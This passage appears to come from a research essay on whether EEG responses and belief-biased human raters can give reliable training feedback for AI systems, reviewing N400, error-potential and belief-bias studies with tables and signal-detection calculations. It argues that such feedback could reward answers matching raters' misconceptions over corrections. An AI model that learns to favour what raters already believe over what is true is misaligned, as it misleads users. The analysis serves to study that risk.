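People's expectations also change as they watch a machine work. *Learning From the Slips of Others* measured how this affects the brain response. Nineteen people watched four algorithms indicate which way an arrow pointed. Two were right 90% of the time and two were right 60%. The researchers described one algorithm in each pair as the work of top programmers and the other as the work of poor ones, but these descriptions had no detectable effect on the brain responses. Trust ratings soon followed actual performance.

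Only the later positive wave differed reliably with the algorithm's record:

| Algorithm's reliability | Average response to an error (microvolts) | Average response to a correct answer (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.29 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 3.61 | 1.23 |

Both algorithms made the same kind of mistake, in which an arrow pointed one way and a light came on at the other side. An error by the reliable algorithm produced a response about 1.7 times as large as an error by the worse one. The response was also larger when people reported more trust in the algorithm. Surprise explains these differences well, but not everything in the table, because errors still produced a larger response than successes did when errors were fairly common. Even the worse algorithm was right more often than not, so the experiment never made success the surprising outcome.

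For a machine in training, this means that the same mistake can carry a different penalty at different times. A detector that looks only at the size of this wave could sensibly set its cut-off halfway between the reliable algorithm's two averages, at about 3.2 microvolts. The unreliable algorithm's average error response is barely above that cut-off, so the detector would miss nearly half of that algorithm's errors if the responses were spread evenly around the average. Real decoders use much more of the recording than one wave, but Poole and Lee also report that frequent errors alter the response and probably make it harder to decode.

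A machine would therefore get the weakest correction as a beginner, when it makes the most mistakes. Kim and colleagues' experiment could not show this, because their replayed recordings came from another robot and could not change as the arm improved. The opposite problem could arise late in training, once an observer has come to trust the machine and knows its habits. A better but unfamiliar move may then surprise her more than anything the machine did as a beginner. If the decoder classifies that surprise as an error, it will discourage the improvement. Nobody appears to have tested this.

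### Brain signals as feedback for language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model's parameters on decoded error responses. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large models directly on human brain data. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system, built for people who cannot easily speak or type. A person looks at an AI-generated image, and a decoder estimates from her scalp recording whether she is satisfied. If she seems dissatisfied, a language model that can also process images rewrites the prompt, and the system generates another image. The language model's parameters never change, so the signal affects only the image in progress.

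Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder on ten people's verdicts of "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", which it predicted correctly about 81% of the time. Unlike the labels in the games, these verdicts are opinions. The share of images users found satisfactory rose with all seven image generators, from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o. But this compares the first image with the last, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the brain signal.

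Training a language model involves far more answers than anyone could read in an electrode cap, so a system that used brain responses would probably have to predict them without a person present. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) does this for simulated driving. One model learns to predict the brain response from images of the road, and its prediction becomes part of the reward. This model plays nearly the same role as a reward model in RLHF, and it would similarly extend an observer's mistaken reactions to scenes she never saw.

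Such a system would also miss falsehoods that readers don't notice. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a picture and then an AI-written description, one word at a time. A decoder could distinguish false words from accurate ones with a score of up to 0.94, on the same scale as in the games, when people caught the false description, but the score fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they missed it. A rule like Kim and colleagues' would therefore reward an unnoticed falsehood about as much as a true statement.

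The result for missed falsehoods is tentative because there were so few of them. People caught between 86% and 91% of the false descriptions, depending on the type, so each person missed only about seven. The decoder couldn't tell missed falsehoods from accurate words. It also couldn't tell them from caught falsehoods, which is odd if the brain really responds to missed falsehoods as it does to accurate words. Too few examples could explain both failures. Because everyone had seen the picture, a miss probably reflected poor attention or memory. A reader who believed the falsehood would have even less reason to react to it, and might react to the correction instead.

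## Brain responses to true and false sentences

The N400 is the brain response that researchers have studied most in people reading sentences, which is what raters do when they judge an assistant's answers. It is a negative shift in voltage, strongest over the middle and back of the scalp, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Every content word produces one. The shift is small after "sugar" in "He takes his coffee with cream and sugar" and large if "dog" appears instead. According to the review *Neuropragmatics*, its size reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory and adjusting it to the context.

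A word that makes a sentence false usually also fits its context badly, so a large N400 could be a response to the falsehood or to the poor fit. One way to separate them is to add "not", which reverses the truth of a sentence without changing the other words.

### Robins, trees and the word "not"

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, showed people simple sentences one part at a time, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle". Participants pressed a button to indicate whether each sentence was true or false. The results for sentences of this kind looked like this:

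| Sentence | Are the two nouns related? | True? | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A robin is a bird." | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
| "A robin is a tree." | No | No | Larger |
| "A robin is not a bird." | Yes | No | Smaller |
| "A robin is not a tree." | No | Yes | Larger |

In sentences without "not", the N400 could have reflected either the sentence's truth or the relation between its nouns. In sentences with "not", it reflected the relation, and "tree" produced the larger N400 even though it made the sentence true. Button-press times showed a similar pattern. People confirmed true sentences faster than they rejected false ones without "not", but with "not" they were faster on the false ones.

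The experiment shows that an early response, the N400, can disregard truth, but it doesn't show that the N400 follows surprise. Someone who has read "A robin is not a" has little reason to expect "bird" or any other particular word, since almost anything could truthfully come next. The result instead suggests that the N400 follows word association, here between "robin" and "bird", which is cruder than an expectation about what is true.

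Robins and trees are also very different things. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) used closer alternatives, such as "George Clooney is (not) an actor" and "George Clooney is (not) a singer". Without "not", the false profession produced a larger N400. With "not", the same profession made the sentence true but still tended to produce the larger N400, though the difference was not statistically reliable. The paper also describes an experiment by Dudschig and colleagues that moved the negation to the front, as in "It is not true that zebras are stripy", to give readers more time to take it in, but the response still didn't depend on whether the sentence was true.

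### Yellow, white and sour trains

The N400 also depends on what readers know about the world, so word association can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment that Haase and colleagues describe, people read that Dutch trains are yellow, white or sour. Yellow is correct, white is false but a sensible colour for a train, and sour is nonsense. Both wrong words produced a larger N400 than "yellow", and "sour" produced the largest, but the brain took no longer to register "white" than "sour".

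For a reader familiar with Dutch trains, "yellow" is both true and expected, while "white" is neither, so the experiment doesn't separate surprise from wrongness. It does show that factual knowledge affects the response within a few hundred milliseconds. The response can only reflect what the reader believes, so someone who mistakenly remembered the trains as white would presumably show the larger response to "yellow", though nobody appears to have tested this.

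### Negation that someone might actually use

People rarely say that a robin is not a tree. They normally use "not" to reject something a listener might have believed, as in "A whale is not a fish". Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, argued that the earlier experiments had confused whether a sentence was true with whether it was natural to say.

They first asked 30 students to rate sentences for truth and naturalness on scales from 1 to 5. They then recorded brain responses while other students read the sentences for comprehension, without judging whether they were true. The analysis included 24 people. The table gives one example of each kind of negated sentence, with average ratings for all 120 sentences of that kind.

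| Example | Truth rating | Naturalness rating | N400 to the last word shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" | 4.52 | 3.90 | Smaller |
| "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe" | 1.39 | 1.36 | Larger |
| "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" | 4.77 | 1.93 | Larger |
| "Bulletproof vests aren't very safe" | 1.25 | 1.26 | Larger |

In the natural sentences, the false word produced the larger N400, just as it did in sentences without "not". In the unnatural ones, the true and false words produced responses of about the same size. Readers can therefore take "not" into account immediately, at least when someone has a reason to say it. This is good evidence against the theory that people always first picture the positive version and then reverse it.

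But this doesn't mean the N400 detects falsehood. The statement about bulletproof vests is obviously true, yet its last word produced as large a response as a false word did. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that after "Bulletproof vests aren't very", people are used to hearing something informative, such as "comfortable" or "cheap". On this account, the true word caused difficulty because readers expected a different kind of word.

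The experiment also lacks the opposite case, a falsehood that sounds natural. For example, the false claim that two differently sized cake pans are equal would sound natural to someone who believed it. The students were told to rate every false sentence as unnatural, so no sentence could be rated both false and natural.

*The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (Rück, Dudschig and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up by Nieuwland that measured how predictable each word was. Truth had the same effect with and without "not" when readers could predict the word, but the earlier pattern returned when they couldn't. This strengthens the case that readers understand "not" quickly, though the brain response followed truth only where truth and expectation agreed.

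Researchers still disagree about negation. In *Informative Use of Negation*, people guessed the meanings of made-up words, a task where it helps to learn what a word does not mean. Even then, the N400 was insensitive to "not". Rück and colleagues warn that reasoning in the field is sometimes circular. Some researchers assume that readers process "not" immediately and ask whether the N400 shows it, while others use the N400 to find out whether they do.

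### Responses that follow truth after more time

With extra time, the brain's response can reflect whether a sentence is true. Herbert and Kübler (2011), in *Dogs Cannot Bark*, describe an experiment in which people read a negated sentence and then saw a picture that confirmed or contradicted it. The N400 depended on word association when the picture appeared after 300 milliseconds, but on whether the sentence was true when the picture appeared after 1,500 milliseconds.

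In one experiment, 18 people listened to statements such as "dogs cannot bark" and short expressions such as "no summer – sun", with a pause of at least one second before the final word. They silently judged whether each one was true or made sense. Brain responses to true and false items differed between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds after the final word. False short expressions produced a larger response than true ones, even though "sun" goes naturally with "summer".

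The task also seems to matter. Haase and colleagues review a study in which Wiswede and colleagues asked one group of readers to judge whether sentences were true and another only to recognize sentences they had just read. Those who judged truth showed an additional response to false sentences between 500 and 800 milliseconds after the last word, or between 800 and 1,000 if the sentence contained "not". The other group showed no such response, though this is only weak evidence that the effect was absent. A rater instructed to judge accuracy is in a similar position to the first group, so brain processes that respond to whether a sentence is true are more likely to influence her choice.

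### Predicting the N400 with a language model

If the N400 depends on how predictable a word is, a program that predicts words should be able to predict the N400. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, which can be converted into statistical surprise in bits. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, to calculate the surprise of the last word in 500 sentences, made from 125 openings with four endings each. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" could end with "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened".

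The researchers had already recorded N400s from 50 people reading these sentences, and they tested how well several measures accounted for the size of the responses. These included the share of people who supplied a given word when asked to complete the sentence, people's ratings of how plausible the sentence was, and two computer measures of how similar the last word's meaning was to the words before it.

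| Measure | Improvement in fit when added alone (chi-squared) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's surprise | 126.6 |
| People's plausibility ratings | 114.5 |
| Similarity of meaning (fastText) | 49.1 |
| Share of people who supplied the word | 31.6 |
| Similarity of meaning (GloVe) | 30.6 |

Once the analysis included GPT-3's surprise, adding the plausibility ratings or the similarity measures did not reliably improve it. The ratings and the model's surprise had a correlation of 0.85, so much of what people call implausible is also improbable as text. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language-model surprise also predicted the N400. Often, when two kinds of sentence produced different N400s, the model's surprise differed in the same direction.

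*Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the N400 grew by about 0.12 microvolts for each bit of surprise. A word to which GPT-3 assigns a probability a thousand times lower than another's carries about ten more bits, so its N400 would be about 1.2 microvolts larger.

GPT-3 learned to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. If a misconception is common in its training text, the false word will have a high probability and the correction may have a low one. The link between surprise and the N400 suggests that readers would then show a larger N400 to the correction. The researchers' sentences varied in predictability and plausibility but did not include popular falsehoods, so this goes beyond their evidence. The model's probabilities also reflect very many writers, and an individual rater may believe something few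 of them do.

The size of the N400 depends on how well the reader was prepared for the word that appeared, and depends little on how firmly she expected a different one. This is another reason not to treat it as a signal that a belief has been violated. Readers strongly expect "month" after "The bill was due at the end of the", but they have no particular word in mind after "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the". An unlikely ending still produces an N400 of similar size in both cases, according to research that Michaelov and colleagues review. In Alexander and Brown's model of the medial frontal cortex, by contrast, the response is larger when a strong prediction fails than when a weak one does.

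The correct answer might therefore produce similar N400s in a rater who is certain that the two cake pans are the same size and a rater who has never thought about their sizes, although only the first has a reason to reject the answer.

### The same statement, read by people who disagree

Most of these experiments use sentences that everyone understands in the same way. In *Right or Wrong?*, Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009) instead chose readers with opposing values. They were 21 members of a strict Christian party in the Netherlands and 22 non-religious men who voted for parties with opposite positions. All participants were male because the Christian party admitted only men at the time. They read statements such as "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action", which had another version with "unacceptable", and rated how far they agreed.

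The word that clashed with a reader's values produced an N400 about half a microvolt larger, as well as positive waves between 200 and 250 milliseconds and between 500 and 650 milliseconds. The two groups showed the same pattern to opposite words. When the researchers put "acceptable" or "unacceptable" before the issue, so that readers did not yet know what the statement was about, the differences disappeared. The response therefore depended on what the statement meant to a particular reader, not on the word alone.

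Reading a statement that conflicts with one's values is closer to a rater reading an unwelcome answer than reading a false sentence about robins is. But surprise may not have caused the brain responses. Van Berkum and colleagues suggest that readers may have expected words that matched their values. However, a quick emotional reaction could also have made them analyse the word more thoroughly, or a word's good or bad associations could be part of its meaning for that reader. Dislike explains the late positive wave more naturally than surprise does, because the wave resembles a known response to unpleasant words and pictures, and participants knew, at least after the practice round, that they would often see statements they disagreed with.

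The N400 effect was also fragile. The main analysis kept only strong reactions in line with the reader's group, and the effect fell from 0.50 to 0.32 microvolts when the researchers added moderate ones. Meng and colleagues found no N400 effect of moral violations in 33 people who read short stories for comprehension, including one in which a driver sped up as children crossed the road. The violations produced a positive wave from about 300 milliseconds, and the later part of this wave varied with ratings of how immoral the events were, even after the analysis accounted for plausibility.

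This failure to find an N400 effect is hard to interpret, because the implausible events in the same experiment did not produce one either, and the positive wave may have cancelled out any effect. Reading about a reckless driver is also different from reading an opinion one rejects, since readers aren't asked to approve of the driver. The two experiments' results are more consistent for the later positive response than for the N400.

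### What readers conclude

In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) examined whether brain responses to text could one day provide feedback for chatbots. Thirteen people read 160 simple statements and judged each one correct, incorrect or uncertain. Half the statements were false, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy". A decoder trained on part of each person's brain data distinguished true from false statements in the remaining data with 62% accuracy. In a separate task with moral statements, it could not distinguish agreement from disagreement.

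False statements did not produce the usual N400 effect. Gherman and Zander suggest that this was because none of the participants were native English speakers. Even so, the participants were wrong or uncertain on only about 9 of the 160 statements, so their judgments were much more accurate than the decoder's.

The researchers removed those nine or so statements from each person's data before training the decoder. This makes sense when the aim is to detect errors that people recognize. But the removed statements included any false ones that the participant believed, and those are the ones that could show whether the decoder follows truth or belief. Nine statements per person would probably have been too few to answer that question.

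People also usually judged the sentences correctly in the experiments that did find N400 effects. Students who rated Nieuwland and Kuperberg's sentences gave obvious truths about things like bulletproof vests an average truth rating of 4.77 out of 5, although the same kind of sentence produced a large N400 in other students. The N400 occurs at an early stage of comprehension, and people who know the facts can have difficulty with a word and still recognize that the sentence is true.

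The students knew the facts, because Nieuwland and Kuperberg had discarded any false sentence with an average truth rating above the middle of the scale. That rule would have excluded any falsehood that most of the students believed.

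## How prior beliefs change judgments of claims and arguments

Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, tested people on falsehoods that many of them were inclined to believe. They wrote 56 claims on 14 public controversies, including biofuels, cannabis and vegan diets for children, with one true and one false claim for each side of each controversy. The true claim for biofuels was that replacing fossil fuels with plant material can reduce carbon emissions, and the false one was that Germany could already meet all its fuel demand from German plants. The true claim against biofuels was that mass production would need new farmland at the expense of rainforests, and the false one was that transport makes biofuels about as bad for the environment as fossil fuels.

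In three of the four experiments, participants stated their position on each issue and later judged every claim true or false as quickly as they could. A claim is belief-consistent if it supports the position a person already holds, whether or not it is true. The claim about Germany's fuel is belief-consistent for a supporter of biofuels and belief-inconsistent for an opponent. Experiment 1 had 73 university students, and experiment 2 had 50 people from an online panel. Experiment 4 had 226 people from the same panel and used a shorter list of 40 claims on 10 issues. The 84 people in experiment 3 judged the colour of words instead.

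| Claim | Accepted in experiment 1 | Accepted in experiment 2 | Accepted in experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-consistent, true | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| Belief-consistent, false | 56% | 60% | 47% |
| Belief-inconsistent, true | 58% | 59% | 62% |
| Belief-inconsistent, false | 37% | 29% | 31% |
| No side taken, true | 66% | 78% | 69% |
| No side taken, false | 47% | 46% | 40% |

In experiment 1, participants accepted true claims more often than false ones, by 30 percentage points when the claims were belief-consistent and 21 points when they were belief-inconsistent, or about 26 on average. They also accepted belief-consistent claims more often than belief-inconsistent ones, by 28 points when the claims were true and 19 when they were false, or about 24 on average. The average effects were 28 points for truth and 29 for belief in experiment 2, and 32 for truth and 17 for belief in experiment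 4.

These figures only partly separate surprise from wrongness. Participants couldn't look anything up, so the truth of a claim could affect their answers only through what they already knew. Someone who knows how much farmland Germany has will be surprised to read that the country could grow all its own fuel, even if she supports biofuels. The experiments therefore compare a person's general position on an issue with her more specific knowledge about it. Abendroth and Richter measured only the general position, so we don't know how strongly each participant expected each claim.

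In experiment 4, the researchers also asked a multiple-choice question to test the knowledge relevant to each claim. For the false claim that the calcium in animal products harms children, for instance, they asked what children need calcium for. People answered 30 of the 40 three-option questions correctly on average, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. Those who knew the relevant fact made fewer mistakes about the claim. The effect of belief remained after the analysis controlled for this knowledge, so people can evidently know a fact and fail to use it when a claim supports their side.

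Climate change was not an ideal topic for experiment 1, since 67 of the 73 students took the same side and only three took the other. Whether some claims were true or false was also debatable. The claim that psychoanalytic therapy "is considered scientific and effective" counted as true because the German authorities officially recognize the therapy, but a participant could reasonably have read it as a claim about the science.

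### Telling claims apart and being willing to accept them

How often a person accepts claims depends both on how well she distinguishes true claims from false ones and on how readily she accepts any claim. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) explains how to apply the theory to arguments, and the same method works for claims. The theory assumes that each claim makes an impression, and that true claims make a stronger one on average. The strength of the impression follows one bell curve for true claims and another for false claims, and the two curves overlap. A person says "true" whenever the impression is stronger than a cut-off called the response criterion.

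If $H$ is the share of true claims that people accept and $F$ is the share of false claims they accept, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ is the response criterion. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The acceptance rates from experiment 1 give these results:

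| Claims | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-consistent | 1.08 | 0.15 | 0.93 | −0.62 |
| Belief-inconsistent | 0.20 | −0.33 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

A sensitivity of 0.93 means that the average true claim made a stronger impression than the average false one by 0.93 standard deviations. Someone guessing would have a sensitivity of 0. A criterion of 0 is a cut-off midway between the average true claim and the average false one. Participants' cut-off for belief-consistent claims, at −0.62, was below the average false claim, so they accepted more than half of the false ones. Their cut-off for belief-inconsistent claims, at 0.07, was almost exactly in the middle.

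On issues where participants in experiment 1 took no side, their criterion was about −0.17. Compared with that, they were lenient towards claims on their own side and a little strict towards claims on the other side, though without that comparison they don't seem especially strict. In the other two experiments, the extra strictness was at least about as large as the extra leniency. So people like these would probably both reward claims that confirm their beliefs and punish claims that contradict them when giving feedback.

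The difference in sensitivity did not recur. The same calculation gives 0.83 for belief-consistent and 0.78 for belief-inconsistent claims in experiment 2, and 0.92 and 0.80 in experiment 4. Pooling rates over many people and claims can also distort sensitivity. Abendroth and Richter's own analysis allowed for differences between people and between claims, and found that belief had no reliable effect on the total number of mistakes in any of the three experiments. Belief instead affected the kind of mistake. In experiment 1, people wrongly rejected 14% of true claims on their own side and 42% of those on the other side. They wrongly accepted 56% of false claims on their own side and 37% of those on the other side.

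A rater who compares two answers doesn't have to judge either of them true. We can still use the model to estimate what would happen if each answer made one of these claims, assuming that the rater chooses the answer that exceeds its own cut-off by more. The probability that she chooses the true one is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ reverses $z$ by turning a position on the bell curve back into a share, and $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the variation in both impressions. When the truth is on the rater's side, the rates from experiment 1 imply that she picks the true answer 84% of the time. On issues where she takes no side, she picks it 63% of the time. When the true answer contradicts her position and the false one supports it, the figure falls to 51%. The rates from experiments 2 and 4 put this last figure at 49% and 61%.

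The participants did not make such comparisons, and a real answer contains reasons as well as a claim. Still, the estimates suggest that prior belief can cancel out most or all of the information about truth in a comparison without giving raters a strong preference for the falsehood. A reward model fitted to a 51–49 split would give the two answers nearly equal scores.

### Judging a word's colour after reading a claim

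*You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2009) introduced the epistemic Stroop task to test whether readers judge the truth of statements even when they have no reason to. In the original Stroop task, people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in blue, because they can't help reading the word. In the epistemic version, people read a simple statement one word at a time and indicate whether the last word is spelled correctly. The statement's truth is irrelevant to the task, but people are slower to answer "yes" when the statement is false. The usual explanation is that they have involuntarily judged the statement false, which inclines them to answer "no".

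Word association is another possible explanation. *Validating the truth of propositions* points out that the original material contained no sentences with "not", so the false statements were also the ones whose words didn't match. A reader could hesitate after "A robin is a tree" because the words don't match, as with the N400, without having judged the sentence false.

Gilead, Sela and Maril (2019), in *That's My Truth*, found a similar effect with opinions. Israeli participants judged whether statements such as "The internet has made people more isolated" were grammatical, and later rated how far they agreed with them. They confirmed that a statement was grammatical faster when they agreed with it. Jarrett (2018), in *Our brains rapidly and automatically process opinions we agree with...*, describes a final study in which participants saw statements such as "coriander is tasty" or "coriander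 is disgusting" and were asked whether the statement was positive or, in other trials, whether it was negative. They said "yes" faster to either question when they shared the opinion, which makes it less likely that people had simply read familiar opinions more easily. Neither opinion about coriander is false, so this effect, like the brain responses of Dutch readers to statements that clashed with their values, can't be a response to wrongness.

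Abendroth and Richter's third experiment used the same controversial claims as the first two. Each word appeared for 450 milliseconds, and participants pressed "yes" if the last word was blue and "no" if it was black. "Yes" responses took about 50 milliseconds longer after false claims than after true ones, and about 26 milliseconds longer after belief-inconsistent claims than after belief-consistent ones.

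A false claim slowed people by roughly 60 milliseconds if it contradicted their position, but did not reliably slow them if it supported their position. People took almost the same time on true claims whether or not they agreed with them, so disagreement alone did not explain the delay.

In experiment 4, truth again made a reliable difference only to belief-inconsistent claims, but belief had no overall effect. The key statistical tests in both experiments were only just significant. In experiment 3, but not experiment 4, people were also slower to answer "no" after false or belief-inconsistent claims. If readers had silently judged a claim false, "no" should have been easy. A simpler explanation is that such claims were distracting.

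The 226 people in experiment 4 did the colour task and also judged the claims openly. In the open judgments, they accepted 80% of true claims on their own side but only 62% of those on the other. The colour task showed no matching hesitation over unwelcome true claims. In the shell game, an early response treated a success as an error, and later judgment could presumably correct this. Here, belief seems to have biased people against unwelcome true claims more when they gave a considered verdict, although a difference of a few milliseconds in the colour task would be easy to miss.

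### Arguments with believable conclusions

Raters often have to judge reasoning as well as facts. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

The standard experiment comes from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about three categories. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be. This argument is valid, but few people believe its conclusion. From the same premises, someone might conclude that some addictive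 things are not cigarettes. That is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

Evans and colleagues put the premises in short articles, told students to assume that everything in the articles was true, and asked them whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

| Argument | Conclusion | Accepted in experiment 1 (24 people) | Accepted in experiment 2 (64 people) | Accepted in experiment 3 (32 people) |
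|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid | Believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people accepted the invalid argument with the believable conclusion twice as often as the valid argument with the unbelievable one. The bias was just as strong in a group who saw only the premises, without the surrounding article. It persisted in the third experiment, even though the researchers stressed and then repeated that people should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed.

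The same student could follow logic on one argument and belief on the next. In experiment 3, everyone judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 people who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected that one, 8 accepted the other. In the first two experiments, people who accepted an unbelievable valid conclusion were more likely to mention the premises when explaining their answers than those who rejected it, and less likely to bring in irrelevant information.

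A person who rejects the conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive may be right about cigarettes, but the researchers asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A rater grading an assistant's reasoning could make the same mistake and mark down a sound argument because she dislikes its conclusion.

### Whether belief affects reasoning or only the criterion

In the first cigarette experiment, people accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they were valid, but accepted unbelievable ones 38 percentage points more often when they were valid. This seems to show that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. Evans and colleagues suggested that people might accept a believable conclusion uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. They also considered that people may not fully understand what "necessarily follows" means, and so may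 rely on their beliefs when a conclusion is consistent with the premises but not proved by them.

A difference in percentages can arise without any difference in reasoning. Trippas and colleagues describe two people who distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well, each with a sensitivity of 1. The lenient one accepts 84% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones, a gap of 34 points. The strict one accepts 31% and 7%, a gap of 24. Comparing the gaps would wrongly suggest that the lenient person reasons better. Pooling their answers would understate both people's sensitivity, because the average acceptance rates of 57% and 28% imply a sensitivity of 0.76.

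Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, tried to separate reasoning from bias with a model in which people either work out whether an argument is valid or guess. In this model, believability can influence both the reasoning and the guessing. They analysed 22 earlier studies and found that ordinary acceptance rates contained too little information to decide between the rival theories, but their own more elaborate experiments suggested that belief affected reasoning.

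Dube, Rotello and Heit disagreed in 2010, concluding that belief changed only the response criterion, the standard an argument must meet to be accepted. They based this on people's confidence in each answer, which let them plot how acceptance of valid and invalid arguments rises as that standard falls. The plot was a curve of the kind signal detection theory predicts, whereas a straight line would have justified comparing acceptance percentages by subtraction. Klauer and Kellen replied that a straight line did fit the plain yes-or-no answers most studies use, and that belief did more than shift the criterion.

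Trippas and colleagues then combined 22 studies with confidence ratings from 993 people, allowing for differences between people, arguments and studies. Sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a negligible difference given the uncertainty in both estimates. The believability of a conclusion therefore seems to have little effect on the average person's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

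Some results differ from the average. In one of the 22 studies, 182 people also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among those who solved at least one puzzle, sensitivity was 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. Among those who solved none, it was 0.49 and 0.55, respectively. More reflective people may therefore reason more carefully about conclusions they doubt. Trippas, Handley and Verde also found in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not simple ones. A change in criterion alone doesn't explain even the original cigarette data, since the pooled rates from experiment 2 give a sensitivity of 1.43 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.67 for believable ones.

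A change in criterion could mean that people demand less evidence for a believable conclusion, or that every argument with a believable conclusion feels stronger. To separate these possibilities, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, gave one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. If believable conclusions only made arguments feel stronger, each group would presumably adjust its standard to the arguments it saw, and the two groups would respond alike. The groups responded differently, which suggests that people demand less evidence when the conclusion is believable.

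This dispute matters for how much developers could recover from biased labels. If belief shifts only the criterion, raters can still tell good answers from bad ones when the answers fit their beliefs equally well. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley control for bias by showing two syllogisms side by side and asking which is valid, so a general readiness to say "valid" favors neither. RLHF comparisons have the same form, but this control fails when only one of the two answers fits the rater's belief, as when a rater compares a misconception they hold with its correction.

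### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome arguments

In research on political and social arguments, Edwards and Smith proposed in 1996 that people search for ways to refute arguments against their beliefs but accept agreeable ones more easily. Evans and colleagues cite a similar finding from Lord, Lepper and Ross, whose participants accepted studies that supported their views at face value and criticized the methods of studies that didn't. An unwelcome argument can then seem weaker simply because people examined it more closely. The same problem arises when people with strong beliefs judge debates between AI models.

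In Abendroth and Richter's data, people made about as many mistakes about claims that contradicted their beliefs as about claims that matched them, and in general they did not take reliably longer over the contradicting claims. Extra scrutiny of unwelcome claims should have made those judgments both more accurate and slower. People did slow down when a true claim contradicted their beliefs or a false one supported them. In experiment 1, this conflict added about 31 milliseconds per word to correctly accepting a true claim and about 46 milliseconds per word to correctly rejecting a false one. For a typical claim of 14 words, that is roughly half a second more on a judgment that took five or six seconds.

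These times come only from correct answers by people told to hurry. A single sentence also gives a reader little to refute. A paid rater who has a long answer and no deadline, or who looks things up, has more opportunity for the kind of refutation that Edwards and Smith described. If she searches only when an answer contradicts her, she will correct some of her misconceptions, but she won't check false claims she already believes.

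### When distrust of surprising claims is reasonable

Surprise is often good evidence that a statement is false, and a reader who gave every surprising claim the benefit of the doubt would believe many false ones. Trippas and colleagues accept that relying on prior belief is useful in many circumstances. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues go further and argue that the contrast between logic and belief is unnecessary if we treat reasoning as probabilistic.

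The cigarette argument shows why this defence is strong. The argument is valid and its conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false. Outside the laboratory, a person who rejects the whole argument has reasoned well. Her answer is a mistake only because she was told to assume the premises. Evans and other colleagues later argued in *Uncertain deduction* (2015) that this kind of task maps "quite poorly" onto real-world reasoning and that reasoning from assumptions usually takes special training.

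For a rater who disagrees with an assistant, we can work out when distrust pays. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the rater's own belief is right with probability $r$ and the assistant's answer with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the assistant is the one in the wrong is

$$P(\text{assistant wrong}) = \frac{r(1-a)}{r(1-a) + (1-r)a}$$

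| Rater right | Assistant right | Chance that the assistant is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% | 32% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% |

In the first row, the rater should trust herself. In the second, she knows just as much, but the assistant is better than she is, so her distrust is usually a mistake. Even a rater who is usually right is justified in distrusting the assistant only if she is right more often than it is, which becomes harder as assistants improve.

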